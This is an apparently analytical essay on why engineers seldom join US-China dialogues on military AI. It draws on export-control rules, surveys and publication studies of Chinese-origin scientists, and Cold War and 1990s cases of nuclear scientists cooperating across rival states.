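*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work, and says it is unclear whether every company paused. The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies resist foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026).

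Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. Altman's view is more convincing for a particular weakness that people haven't yet had time to fix, but a clearance rule would affect the whole field, where Soghoian's view is more convincing. The government often requires clearances from private employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

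### An invitation to Singapore

Suppose a think tank invites two engineers to Singapore for three days to compare ways of testing drone vision systems. Priya is an Indian citizen working in California on a temporary visa. Her employer sells drones to farmers and the US Army. Liu works at a university laboratory in Beijing that studies how drones recognise objects and gets some of its funding from the Chinese military.

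Priya's legal position depends mostly on what she plans to say.

| What Priya might share | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| A published method for deciding how many test flights to run | She can share it freely |
| Unpublished tests of the farm drone's ordinary camera | Probably no licence, unless Liu's university is on the Entity List |
| Design details of the drone's infrared camera | She probably needs a licence |
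| Tests of the army's version | The arms rules apply, and the State Department refuses licences for China |

Meeting in Singapore doesn't avoid these rules. If Priya explains controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen there, the law treats the technology as having been sent to China. Berkeley Lab's guidance calls this a "deemed re-export". Her company could apply for a licence, but the decision might come after the meeting.

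Her own nationality matters as well. When the company applied for her visa, it may have had to certify whether it needed a licence to share controlled technology with her. If it needed one for the infrared camera and never got it, she shouldn't know the design. Returning to California may also be harder for her than for a colleague with an American passport. If her visa has expired, she must get a new one abroad, and a consulate can send applications from people in sensitive fields for extra security checks.

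Priya then has to ask her employer. The law lets her attend and discuss the published method, but the company can still refuse. It owns the test data and has promised the army to protect some of it, and its lawyers would have to read her slides. If she worked at a university, she would probably ask a compliance office. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* says that most university research involves no deemed exports, but tells staff to get in touch if controlled technology may be involved and they are unsure. Stony Brook was one of the 30 universities the Pentagon ordered to carry out audits. A university with Pentagon grants would also check whether Liu's laboratory was on the Section 1286 list, and might refuse even if it wasn't.

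Liu can enter Singapore without a visa for a short stay, and the reported advice about the United States doesn't cover his trip, but his university has to approve it. If his job gives him access to state secrets, he needs official permission to leave China, and if his test pictures came from the military, he almost certainly can't show them to Priya. His superiors may also wonder why someone who works for a US Army supplier wants to hear how they test drones.

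If everyone says yes, Priya and Liu will probably discuss published methods. They may still clear up misunderstandings, but their lawyers and superiors will have removed the test pictures and failure rates they would have learned the most from.

### What each engineer stands to lose

Wilfully breaking American export law can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, is one of the few scientists to have gone to prison for it. In 2009 a federal judge sentenced him to four years for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project. A jury found that Roth had broken the law deliberately, so his case is weak evidence of what would happen to Priya after a careless remark. But the government can impose civil fines without proving intent. In China, illegally giving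 state secrets to foreigners can lead to life imprisonment in the most serious cases.

Priya and Liu are much more likely to face less serious consequences, such as an internal investigation, a delayed visa or a manager who stops trusting them with sensitive work. The gains are also small, and harder to show. The meeting may be confidential and leave them with nothing to publish, and nobody would know if their work prevented a drone accident.

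An employer may be more cautious than the engineer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Priya values the trip at $5,000 and thinks an investigation would cost her $500,000 in legal fees and lost earnings. She should go if she puts the chance of an investigation below 1%. Her company gains perhaps $500 from the trip and could lose a $5 million army contract, so it should agree only if the chance is below 0.01%. If both estimate the risk at 0.1%, Priya wants to go and her company stops her. The organisers would receive a polite refusal and couldn't tell that she had been willing to come.

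## Is there evidence that technical experts stay away?

Technical experts seem to be scarce in unofficial talks on military AI, but no organiser appears to have published how many it invited and how many refused. There is better evidence on chilling effects, in which people give up lawful activity because they fear penalties or suspicion. Most of it comes from university scientists in the United States, and it shows that political and security pressure made many of them warier of working with China. American and Chinese scientists still write many AI papers together, however. None of this evidence examines how engineers decide whether to attend a dialogue about drones.

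### Who attends?

Xu and Sun (2024) also say in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that few technical experts attend track 2 talks on AI, but they too give no count. Sun probably knows at least one dialogue well, since he works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings. Outsiders can't easily check his impression, because public accounts of those talks name leaders and session chairs more often than ordinary members. Brookings has also called the teams "national security technology experts", which could describe a software engineer or a lawyer who writes about drones.

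Another dialogue, on the digital economy, does publish its delegation lists. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates' names and jobs for the October 2025 round in Beijing. None of the eight Americans was listed as an engineer or AI researcher. Their leader, Dennis Blair, is a retired admiral, and the others work in investment, insurance, consulting, trade policy or US-China relations. About four of the 16 Chinese delegates had technical jobs: the dean of a university's chip school, a professor at an institute of advanced technology, an executive in the silicon wafer industry, and the director of an AI strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

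Job titles are a rough guide to technical expertise, because an investor may have trained as an engineer. Still, this round covered chips, AI and wireless networks, so military secrecy can't easily explain why the Americans brought no engineers. The participants saw a similar shortage of technical experts in official diplomacy and recommended that governments put more of them on their delegations.

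Accounts conflict on whether technical experts attended the official Geneva talks of May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Asia Society thinks the necessary technical expertise was "sorely lacking". The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists the agencies that took part, which doesn't settle whether they sent technical experts. China's list includes its science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator, all of which deal with AI, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as supporting agencies. The accounts may differ partly because they define expertise differently. A diplomat might see an official who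 knows AI policy in detail as a technical expert, but someone who tests models might not.

Technical experts in the US and China don't avoid all contact with each other. Scientists attend some US-China meetings in large numbers, including the IDAIS meetings on catastrophic risk. If experts are avoiding something, it is more likely to be military subjects or the kind of meeting policy institutes run.

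### Warnings about employers and careers

Guest and colleagues give three reasons why a researcher might skip a safety dialogue or regret going. Employers may refuse to send staff who could pass ideas to a rival. Other people may see meeting Chinese or American counterparts as disloyal, which could hurt a participant's career or credibility. Officials may also suspect private citizens of trying to conduct foreign policy, and react badly.

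These are judgements, since Guest and colleagues didn't survey employers or follow anyone's career. The judgements do have a precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Some people associated with Pugwash lost influence because of it, and visa problems sometimes kept others from attending.

Guest and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the danger of leaks, because a researcher who wants to share an idea can already publish it or present it at a conference. An employer who accepted this argument would have less reason to stop staff from taking part. But the argument works best for university researchers, since a company that forbids its engineers to publish may reasonably want to keep them out of the dialogue too.

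The two Americans who described the Thailand talks to DefenseScoop had both joined the series after retiring from government. Shanahan, the retired general, said he understood why many people were sceptical of such meetings, but he kept attending. A retired general has less to lose from suspicion than an engineer who needs a security clearance for her next project. But two people are too few to establish a pattern, and organisers would have reason to invite former officials even if nobody feared for their career, because former officials can brief their old colleagues.

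### What scientists of Chinese origin say they fear

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect comes from the China Initiative, a programme the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. By 2022, officials had openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted about two dozen. Many cases concerned failure to disclose Chinese links on grant applications. In January 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and his laboratory closed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the department ended the programme, at least in name, soon afterwards.

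*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the 1,304 who replied, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Of all respondents, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

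The researchers also asked the 445 people who meant to avoid federal grants why. Two thirds worried that their work with Chinese colleagues would bring them under suspicion, and 84% feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The second fear seems especially relevant to dialogues, because a trip to meet Chinese engineers can create new affiliations, expenses and contacts to report. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to consider avoiding grants, and their greater fear of doing research accounted for the difference.

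Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably too high. They had no national list from which to draw a random sample, and they ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's case. Worried scientists may have been more willing to reply, and some may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. If scientists who worried about collaborating with China were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, the true share would be about 48% instead of 65%, which is still large.

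A larger problem is that people can worry about collaboration and still take part in it. The survey also asked about academic life in general, and 65% of the respondents who felt unsafe gave anti-Asian hatred and violence as a reason. Some of their fear would remain even if export rules, investigations and secrecy laws disappeared.

### What changed in their work?

Publication records can show whether scientists changed their behaviour. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021, public records showed cases against at least 214 scientists, 90% of them involving China.

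In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) looked for effects on the much larger number of life scientists whom nobody had accused. They compared 35,140 American laboratory leaders who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

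Average yearly citations in the group without Chinese partners fell from 114 before the investigations to 48 afterwards, mostly because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. In the group with Chinese partners, citations fell from 384 to 147, which is 38% of the earlier level, compared with 42% in the other group. Scientists with Chinese partners therefore received about 9% fewer citations than the comparison would predict. After the researchers adjusted for ethnicity and earlier output, the gap was about 10%. The number of medical papers fell by only about 2%.

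It isn't clear why citations fell so much more than papers. The work may have become less useful, or other scientists may have avoided citing it. The pandemic also disrupted travel to China, but the gap had already begun to open in 2019.

The team's interviews with 12 scientists provide more direct evidence. Most of the scientists were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some knew the rules allowed them to have both Chinese partners and American grants, but felt they had to choose because any reporting mistake could bring intense scrutiny. This is a chilling effect in the strict sense, since people gave up something they were free to do. But interviews with 12 people, mostly senior life scientists, are weak evidence about engineers who work on target recognition.

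*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such effects went beyond government policy, using online CVs and publication records from science and engineering. It inferred from names who was ethnically Chinese. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied on American science showed little or no such decline.

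Many of these changes began before the China Initiative, which suggests that formal rules weren't the only cause. The changes also affected ethnically Chinese scientists with no professional ties to China, and people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, who were probably born in America. Student applications and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were responding to perceived hostility and the risk to their reputations.

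This makes the chilling effect look more widespread, but it weakens the connection to military secrets. A student who chooses Toronto over Texas because he feels unwelcome isn't responding to a limit on sharing drone data. Flynn and colleagues group together the rhetoric, policies and public hostility that grew after 2016, so their main estimates can't isolate the effect of security rules.

A newer study includes more of the fields that matter for AI. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners came from elsewhere. After US-China tensions grew, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and were more likely to change research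 topics.

By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Li and colleagues found that these exits were most common in engineering and computing and in mathematics and physics. Changing topics seemed to protect some scientists from losing money, but not those in high-risk fields such as nanotechnology and electronics. In those fields, scientists who moved further from their old subjects lost even more.

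A scientist counts as having stopped research if she publishes nothing for three years, so a computer scientist who joined a secretive company would look the same as one who gave up research out of fear. The measure of topic changes compares the journals a scientist cites over time, so it can show that she changed topics but not whether she left work with military uses. A fall in funding could mean that agencies rejected more applications or that scientists submitted fewer.

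All four studies are about scientists in American universities, or people who might have joined them. They provide little evidence about engineers in defence companies and AI laboratories, and almost none about how Chinese engineers respond to their own government's secrecy rules. But they show that an investigation of a few hundred people can change the behaviour of thousands, and it would be surprising if engineers with more sensitive knowledge were completely unaffected.

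### AI researchers still write papers together

American and Chinese technical experts still write many AI papers together, which suggests that security fears have not driven them apart completely. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans and kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

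There are signs that joint US-China research on AI has slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of joint US-China papers on AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. That is an average of about 13% growth a year, but growth in the final year was only 2.1%. The paper also links a fall in the international share of machine-learning research between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) found no clear trend in the yearly number of computer science papers that linked the United States, the European Union and China.

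Two countries can publish many papers together because both have many scientists, even if those scientists don't especially prefer to work together. If the United States and China each produced a quarter of the world's researchers, and everyone picked one partner at random, one pair in eight would join an American and a Chinese researcher. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate countries' preferences for one another across science. The preference between the United States and China was close to zero, and has fallen since 2015. So the two countries can be each other's biggest partners while their scientists are becoming less inclined to collaborate.

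A decline may have causes other than security. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If fear of leaking military technology had been the main cause, the share should have fallen further in engineering than in psychology.

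The paper points instead to the growth of research within China. A Chinese university might publish 1,000 papers one year, 250 with foreign coauthors, and 1,500 a few years later, 270 with foreign coauthors. The share with foreign coauthors would fall from 25% to 18%, even though the number rose slightly. Such growth could explain much of the overall trend even if fear changed the behavior of thousands of scientists in the United States.

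AI writing tools may also have contributed to the fall in international co-authorship. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of the journal *PLOS ONE*, suggests that some authors who had relied on native English speakers to help write their papers now use AI instead. The study doesn't rule out political causes, and it cites work by Geng, Wu and Chen, who linked the China Initiative to a substantial fall in US-China co-authorship.

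### Does open research survive where security exchange doesn't?

IDAIS meetings are busy while military talks appear to be short of engineers, which could suggest that open research has survived and security-related exchange has not. Yaqi Li makes a version of this argument in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 student prize essay in China Focus. Li argues that joint research on AI governance grew while cooperation between the governments broke down, because private foundations could pay for the research and it needed no diplomatic agreement. In March 2026, for instance, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced models.

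But one of the essay's main examples of a durable channel is the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, in which policy specialists discuss weapons. Joint technical work on weapons seems to be missing. It is hard to say that engineers withdrew from such work on AI, because there is no record that they ever did much of it together. There is a precedent in the nuclear field, where American and Chinese weapons laboratories had an exchange that ended in the 1990s.

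Joint papers also differ from dialogues in ways unrelated to secrecy. A professor in Boston may write a paper with a former student who now works in Beijing, and both get credit for it without having to spend three days in meetings with retired officials. Frequent co-authorship therefore shows that many technical experts are willing to work with colleagues in the other country, but not that they would accept an invitation to discuss missiles.

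### Other reasons for absence

Some engineers object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, and Google let its contract expire. An engineer who shared their objections might avoid any meeting with military officers, but might equally want to attend one about stopping drones from killing people by mistake. Moral objection is probably a better explanation for why some experts don't build weapons than for why some don't discuss limits on them.

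Talks also offer little career reward, especially to university researchers who need publications. Companies have reasons not to send valuable engineers, particularly if the organisers want the same people to come back every six months. These incentives would keep experts away even from talks on harmless subjects, as the digital economy delegation might suggest.

Travel is a separate worry. After several academics were detained on ordinary trips, *Student hostages in culture war*, a 2025 editorial in a scientific journal, predicted that international scientists would weigh the risks before attending American conferences. The participants in the digital economy dialogue asked Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese AI and chip researchers, who may be absent because they can't get visas rather than because they are unwilling to attend.

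Organisers' choices about whom to invite may matter more than any of these causes. Guest and colleagues recommend people who have good connections to the groups that a dialogue hopes to influence, and mention fluent English as a possible criterion. They also suggest that organisers consider leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, unless their presence seems particularly valuable. An organiser who followed all this advice could easily end up with mostly former officials and a few professors, even if nobody declined an invitation. The advice was for safety dialogues made up mainly of technical people, so organisers at a foreign policy institute would probably start with even fewer engineers on their lists.

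The agenda also affects who attends. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared official definitions of terms such as "lethality", a military lawyer may well have been more useful than an engineer who trains neural networks. The group in Thailand was drafting guidelines for testing AI weapons, which should need engineers much more. A full list of its members would therefore be good evidence. If many were engineers, the subject of a meeting would seem to affect who attends more than fear of the rival does.

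For now, who gets invited and what is on the agenda seem the simplest explanation for much of the absence, because they can explain both why the American digital economy team lacked engineers and why few engineers take part in military talks. Security fears probably add to the absence when the subject is weapons, but any estimate of how much would be close to a guess.

### Do missing experts keep the talks shallow?

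The absence of experts could also make the talks shallow, as Xu and Sun's argument about narrow, geopolitical talks implies. On this view, nobody present can make the talks deeper, though their shallowness may also keep experts away.

Engineers could be absent from these talks even if none of them had turned down an invitation or worried about secrecy. A group without engineers discusses principles, because that is what its members know. The organisers then plan the next round around the same subjects and invite the same people. An engineer who sees the agenda correctly concludes that she isn't needed.

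Official talks could fall into the same pattern. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao describes the same gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society does, and calls for more systematic channels between officials and technical experts. Until those exist, officials may avoid technical commitments because they can't judge them.

The Geneva talks are a small piece of evidence against relying too much on experts. If the Carnegie Endowment's account is right, the American delegation included technical experts, and the talks still went badly because the Chinese delegates had come to discuss something else. Engineers can't compare test methods with diplomats, and even if both sides sent engineers, they would need permission to say anything useful.

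Tension between the countries may instead cause both problems. It could make governments refuse deep cooperation and, separately, make scientists nervous about China. Shallow talks and absent experts would then appear together even if neither caused the other. The studies of American scientists fit this explanation fairly well. They measure reactions to political and security pressure, not to the depth of any dialogue, so they are better evidence that tension affects researchers directly than that shallow cooperation drives them away.

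### What invitation records could show

Attendance lists don't show whether engineers are scarce because they declined or because few were invited. Suppose two dialogues each have two engineers among 40 participants, but the first invited only those two, while the second invited 20 and 18 refused. Only the second dialogue has a problem with engineers staying away.

Organisers could answer much of the question by recording whom they invite, what the meeting is about, who declines and whether the engineer or her employer made the decision. The same records for military AI meetings among allies would also help, because fear of helping a rival should matter much less there.

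| Main reason for absence | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Organisers prefer policy people | Few engineers receive invitations, and most of those accept |
| Security rules or suspicion | Engineers or their employers refuse military talks with a rival but accept them with allies |
| Moral objection | Engineers refuse military talks with allies too |
| Little career reward | More engineers accept when they can publish or their employers reward attendance |
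| Agenda needs no engineers | More engineers accept when the programme includes testing |

Researchers would need to treat stated reasons with care, because people may politely say "I'm too busy" whatever their real reason. An experiment would avoid part of this problem. Researchers could send engineers realistic descriptions of a meeting and randomly vary one detail, such as whether it concerns medical software or drones, or whether the other delegation is Chinese or British. If 50% would accept one version and 30% the other, the study would need about 93 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than twice the attendance at a typical Brookings-Tsinghua round, but manageable for a survey. People who say they would go might still change their minds after a company lawyer got involved.

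A different test is needed to find out whether the absence of experts makes talks shallow, rather than the reverse. Organisers who run several working groups could choose at random which ones get two engineers, then ask outside readers to judge how specific each group's proposals are. If the groups with engineers produced clearer test methods, that would suggest that missing experts are a cause of shallow talks. A few groups would provide too little evidence, so the experiment would have to run across several dialogues.

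As an easier first step, organizers of the existing dialogues could search their old emails. They could count how many engineers they invited, how many said no and how many refusals came from an employer, then publish the totals without naming anyone.

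## When have scientists from rival states worked together on weapons problems?

Rival states have let their nuclear weapons scientists work together several times, even on sensitive problems. American officials gave the Soviet Union the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Soviet and American teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. American and Chinese weapons laboratories held joint workshops in the 1990s, until a spying scandal ended them. The scientists were mostly willing, and their governments decided whether they could meet and what they could discuss.

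### Locks for the other side's bombs

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It guards against thieves and rogue officers. The United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American officials hoped Soviet engineers would copy them. Bucknall and colleagues note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

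The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the success of such transfers depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A competent engineer who hears that a bomb can have a coded lock can design the lock without help. A more complex safety system requires tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't easily write down, so engineers from the two countries have to work together long enough to pass it on. They also have to reveal more. An American helping to build a lock deep inside a Chinese warhead would need to know how that warhead worked, or explain how an American one did.

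China asked for this kind of help and didn't get it. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. They also asked him for help with PALs, and he passed the request to Washington. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

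The legal reason is open to question, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Officials may have been more worried about what American engineers would have to disclose. By 1994, Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia had helped China with PALs despite the American refusal.

### Measuring explosions together

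In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for detecting underground nuclear tests. Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would use the system, began only in 1994. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish seismologist who chaired the group, describes its work in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013).

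The experts met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people at home built stations and tested equipment. By 1978 they had a basic design for a network of more than 50 seismic stations, with a system for exchanging data and international centres to process it. They tried it out in 1984, when 75 stations in 37 countries sent measurements to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Most of the events they analysed were earthquakes, so Soviet and American scientists could practise detecting explosions without discussing either country's bombs.

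Governments limited the group to seismology for political reasons, and in 1984 the stations mostly sent figures taken from their recordings instead of the recordings themselves. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed sharing more detailed data. Sixty countries took part in the last large test, which began in 1995 and was designed to have the main stations send digital data continuously. The group's work ended when the treaty was concluded in 1996, and its system became the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring network.

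Dahlman credits the group's success to its formal mandate, which gave governments a reason to commit staff and money without committing them to negotiate. He also mentions its stable leadership, with only two chairmen in 20 years. But the group's success doesn't show that better monitoring leads to a treaty. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, yet governments carried out more than 1,500 such tests in the 30 years after 1963. The United States and China have signed the 1996 treaty, but neither has ratified it.

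The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was shorter and much more intrusive. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it at their Washington summit in December 1987, according to a statement from the Reagan Library (1988). A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but had never come into force, partly because the two countries disagreed about how to measure an explosion.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter by setting off one nuclear device in Nevada in August and another near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, Soviet and American teams attended both tests with their own equipment. The Americans favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which showed how powerful the explosion was. The teams could compare this result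 with seismic measurements taken far away.

The Nevada test cost $25 million and had no other purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. Neither side had to explain how its bomb worked. The monitoring rules that followed let the host fit devices to keep visitors' equipment from picking up an explosion's first electrical signals, which could have revealed details of the bomb's design. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

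The Joint Verification Experiment was deep cooperation despite fears of spying. Both delegations included intelligence agents, and the Soviet visitors caused tension among workers at the Nevada site, according to *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an oral history with an American official who took part in the negotiations. The experiment worked because both leaders wanted the treaty and the scientists had to measure only one quantity. It also needed weapons scientists, who took part. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a participant recalls that the teams built trust step by step.

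In 1986, Thomas Cochran, of an American environmental group, and Evgeny Velikhov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. In an interview for Columbia University, Cochran also describes a later project that tested whether radiation detectors could check limits on nuclear weapons aboard ships in the Black Sea. Both projects were unofficial, but the Americans needed Soviet permission to put seismometers near the test site.

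### The US-China laboratory exchange

American and Chinese weapons scientists got to know each other slowly, through visits. Many were arranged by Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to China's weapons programme. In 1990 he invited five Americans to Lop Nur, although the Chinese knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, reports that what such visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely.

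The official exchange began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts with China (Prindle, 1998, *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*). Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, says Einhorn's request approved something the laboratories had been building for more than ten years.

Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, that October. Its scientists were candid and wanted to work together on subjects such as shock waves, laser fusion and computational physics, but they didn't tell him about the nuclear test China conducted that same week, which he only learned about later. The Americans also set limits, and had already refused a Chinese request to visit the Nevada Test Site.

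Hecker recommended starting with basic science, the conversion of defence work to civilian uses, the protection of nuclear materials, and weapons safety. The State Department approved work on only non-proliferation and the protection of materials. Many officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. A group from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories' contacts.

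The exchange held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998, the two countries held a week-long demonstration in Beijing to show Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and careful accounting to stop anyone from stealing nuclear material. The work was useful, but most Chinese weapons scientists worked on very different subjects. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related subjects.

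Fear of espionage helped to narrow the agenda for US-Chinese cooperation, and Hecker says the Americans then lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons researchers. The approved programme had little for those researchers to do, and Hecker doesn't say they became afraid to meet Americans. This is some of the best historical evidence that shallow cooperation can keep experts away.

### How the Cox Report ended the exchange

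In 1995 a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had obtained detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee began investigating spying at the weapons laboratories as well.

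The Cox Committee's public report, released on 25 May 1999, concluded that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets*. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhu Bangzao, said that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country. According to the Arms Control Association, the Chinese government also argued that plenty of information on American weapons was publicly available.

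An American panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had already found that China had obtained classified information by espionage. The information had probably sped up China's work, but China had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than copy American ones. These findings did not fit very well with either China's blanket denial or the strongest American accusations. The panel also asked for a separate assessment of contacts between the laboratories, because such contacts could help with safety and non-proliferation.

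Nobody has publicly shown that the leak came from the exchange. Marco Di Capua, who worked on the exchange at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, defended it in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999). The Cox Report had suggested that weapons scientists were meeting without proper controls, but according to the summary of Di Capua's paper, "elaborate controls" applied from the beginning. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critical assessment published by Stanford University, also includes his defence. Di Capua and Hecker both had reason to defend work they had taken part in, but the Jeremiah panel, which had less at stake, also saw some value in such contacts.

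The scandal did great damage at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist, and prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks the plea understated how seriously Lee had broken security rules. Senator Richard Shelby called for a "tourniquet" on foreign scientists' visits to the laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*.

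American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, but it was the Chinese government that ended contact with the laboratories. Hu later told Hecker that the report had humiliated China's weapons scientists. Many ordinary Chinese people believed its accusations, and even some of the scientists' friends and relatives seemed to think their achievements were stolen. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals to restore their reputations.

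By 2004 both groups of scientists wanted to start again. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, would agree only if a senior American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get agreement on the first point but not the second, because officials in the Bush administration still accepted what the Cox Report implied. The Obama administration didn't provide the letter either.

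The laboratory exchange therefore supports the claim about security concerns, although they weren't the only obstacle. American fear of espionage led to the accusation, and wounded pride on the Chinese side then helped keep the exchange closed. The experts stayed away for years because their governments couldn't agree on what to say about the past. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported a proposal by Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, to resume with less sensitive activities, but the weapons laboratories still haven't revived the exchange.

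Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institute did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Chinese weapons scientists also worked with Russian weapons institutes, mostly on science relevant to weapons, from the early 1990s until at least 2020, apparently. These scientists were clearly willing to work with foreigners when their government approved.

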